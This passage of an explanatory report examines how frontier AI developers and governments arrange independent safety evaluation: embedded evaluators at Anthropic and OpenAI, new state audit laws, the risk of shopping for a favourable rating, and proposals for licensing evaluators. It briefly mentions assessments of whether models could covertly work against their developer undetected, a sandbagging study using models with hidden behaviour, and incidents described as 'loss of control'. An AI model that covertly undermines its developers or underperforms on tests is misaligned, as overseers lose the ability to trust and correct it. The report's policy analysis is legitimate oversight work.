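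On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that, for METR, come close to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

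Other evaluators get less than METR does. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who work for the regulator, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

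OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
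| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

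These investigations are useful, but they don't give assessors the access an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

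OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Employees may still hesitate to talk. In October the company fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

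The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in late September, calls for less than Altman had promised. In it, Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't explain how to conduct a review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, because a company can satisfy such a general request with a short, narrow assessment by an evaluator it chose.

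### What the new state laws require

Several American states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Their laws often use the term independent verification organisation for a body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria, usually under an official licence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the laws and bills, including these:

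| Law or bill | What it requires | Who approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 | No agency named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Verification organisations can earn a state designation, but developers don't have to use them | Government Operations Agency |
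| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Up to five approved organisations may assess AI systems in a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months | Commerce Department |

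Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. A developer covered by the Illinois law could hire an auditor with a designation from California, which regulates auditors but does not require audits. Neither state appears to require the developer to do so.

The wording of the Illinois law also limits what an audit will show. Each large developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with one section of the law. Among other things, that section requires the developer to publish a framework describing how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied without judging its latest model to be safe. "Retain" also suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor, even though the auditor must remain financially independent of it.

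In Connecticut, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This should increase demand for verification, but a company that wants protection from lawsuits has reason to look for a lenient verifier. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make verifiers immune from suit except for wilful misconduct, so an evaluator who was merely careless would have little to fear from the courts.

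### The lesson of the credit ratings

Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to judge their risk. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had reason to rate generously, and securities full of risky mortgages received top ratings. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

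Even honest agencies would have produced some of this error. Suppose three agencies judged independently, and each had a 30% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating. A bank that could ask all three and publish only the best rating would get a top rating for that security about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A developer that can approach several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report has the same advantage.

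The rating agencies had official government designation, so California's designations won't be enough by themselves. The important questions are who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who controls publication and who checks its work.

Developers often pay for their own evaluations at present. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds Accenture's work and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with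 nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

The administrator would also choose the evaluator, through a competition judged first on competence and then on price. A developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already uses a simpler arrangement. It can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and charge the firm for the review.

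Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. This would prevent a company from hiding a bad result, but it may give outsiders less detail than METR's current reports. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with redactions only for sensitive information. Other experts could then find mistakes in an assessment, but there would be more disputes over secrets.

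Financial auditing offers a model for checking the evaluators. A 2002 American law created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect firms that audit public companies. Compulsory fees from those companies fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the AI proposal goes further than the system it is modeled on.

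The proposal would also need several institutions that don't exist yet, including the fund and bodies to certify evaluators. The leading developers release models about two months apart on average, and a separate competition for each model could easily take that long. The administrator could avoid this delay by approving a pool of evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation. All four people who wrote the proposal belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too have a professional interest in a larger role for outside evaluators.

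Better funding rules wouldn't remove every source of bias. Evaluators and developers' safety staff come from the same small community and often agree on which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this leads evaluators to neglect everyday harms, such as unfair decisions about job applicants. Government hiring doesn't solve the problem, since Jade Leung of the UK institute, like Brundage, came from OpenAI.

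### What each side does better

Private evaluators don't have to follow civil service pay scales. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield even the licensing body from government salary caps and political changes. But evaluators need funding to offer high salaries. Most are nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they still need a viable business model. The UK institute is publicly funded and doesn't have to please a developer to keep its funding.

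Voluntary arrangements with private evaluators can also begin quickly. METR had six people inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits won't start until 2028. But Anthropic could end its arrangement just as quickly, and a developer that never made such a promise would face no audit.

Governments have a clear advantage in classified knowledge. Private evaluators can test whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but unless a government gives them access to classified information, they may not know which details a particular terrorist group is missing.

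Government evaluators should also be more accountable to the public than private ones, because legislatures can question officials and citizens can request official records, but in the United States this has worked poorly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials released 132 pages in September, after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the government's voluntary testing framework. Officials later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. METR was more open about its disagreement with Anthropic than the government has been about how it tests models. But METR publishes because it chooses to and has negotiated the right, and citizens have little recourse if it stops.

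Only a government can compel a developer to act on a finding. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a "loss of control".

### A state institute that checks private evaluators

These strengths suggest building on the division of labour that Stein and colleagues proposed, in which the state keeps the most sensitive tests. Private evaluators could also embed in a company for long periods to examine its monitoring and controls, while a state institute repeated a sample of their assessments. A separate licensing body would use the institute's findings to decide which evaluators could continue.

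The sample could be fairly small. Suppose an evaluator completes 20 assessments a year and five are unsound. If the institute repeats four at random and always recognises an unsound assessment, it has a 72% chance of catching at least one. If only one of the 20 is unsound, the chance falls to 20%. The institute should therefore also repeat assessments where a mistake would be especially dangerous and those that attract credible complaints, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for their licensing body.

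The institute could also test evaluators without warning by giving them a model in which it had planted a weakness. Forensic laboratories are sometimes tested in a similar way, with known samples disguised as ordinary cases. The UK institute has relevant experience because its study of sandbagging used models with deliberately hidden behaviour. An evaluator that missed an obvious weakness would have to explain why its other reports should be trusted.

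A separate body should license evaluators, because an institute that both tested models and licensed other testers could favour its own methods or punish a competitor. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this problem, since the Commerce Department would license evaluators while the US centre, which is part of the same department and runs its own tests, would develop the standards. Licences should also be limited to particular kinds of work, so that an evaluator with expertise in AI classroom tutors can't automatically assess hacking abilities.

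An institute with this role would still need skilled testers of its own, or it might soon be unable to tell a good assessment from a bad one. It would also need the evaluator's full records and the exact model version the evaluator examined. Outside the EU, it would have to ask the developer for that version.
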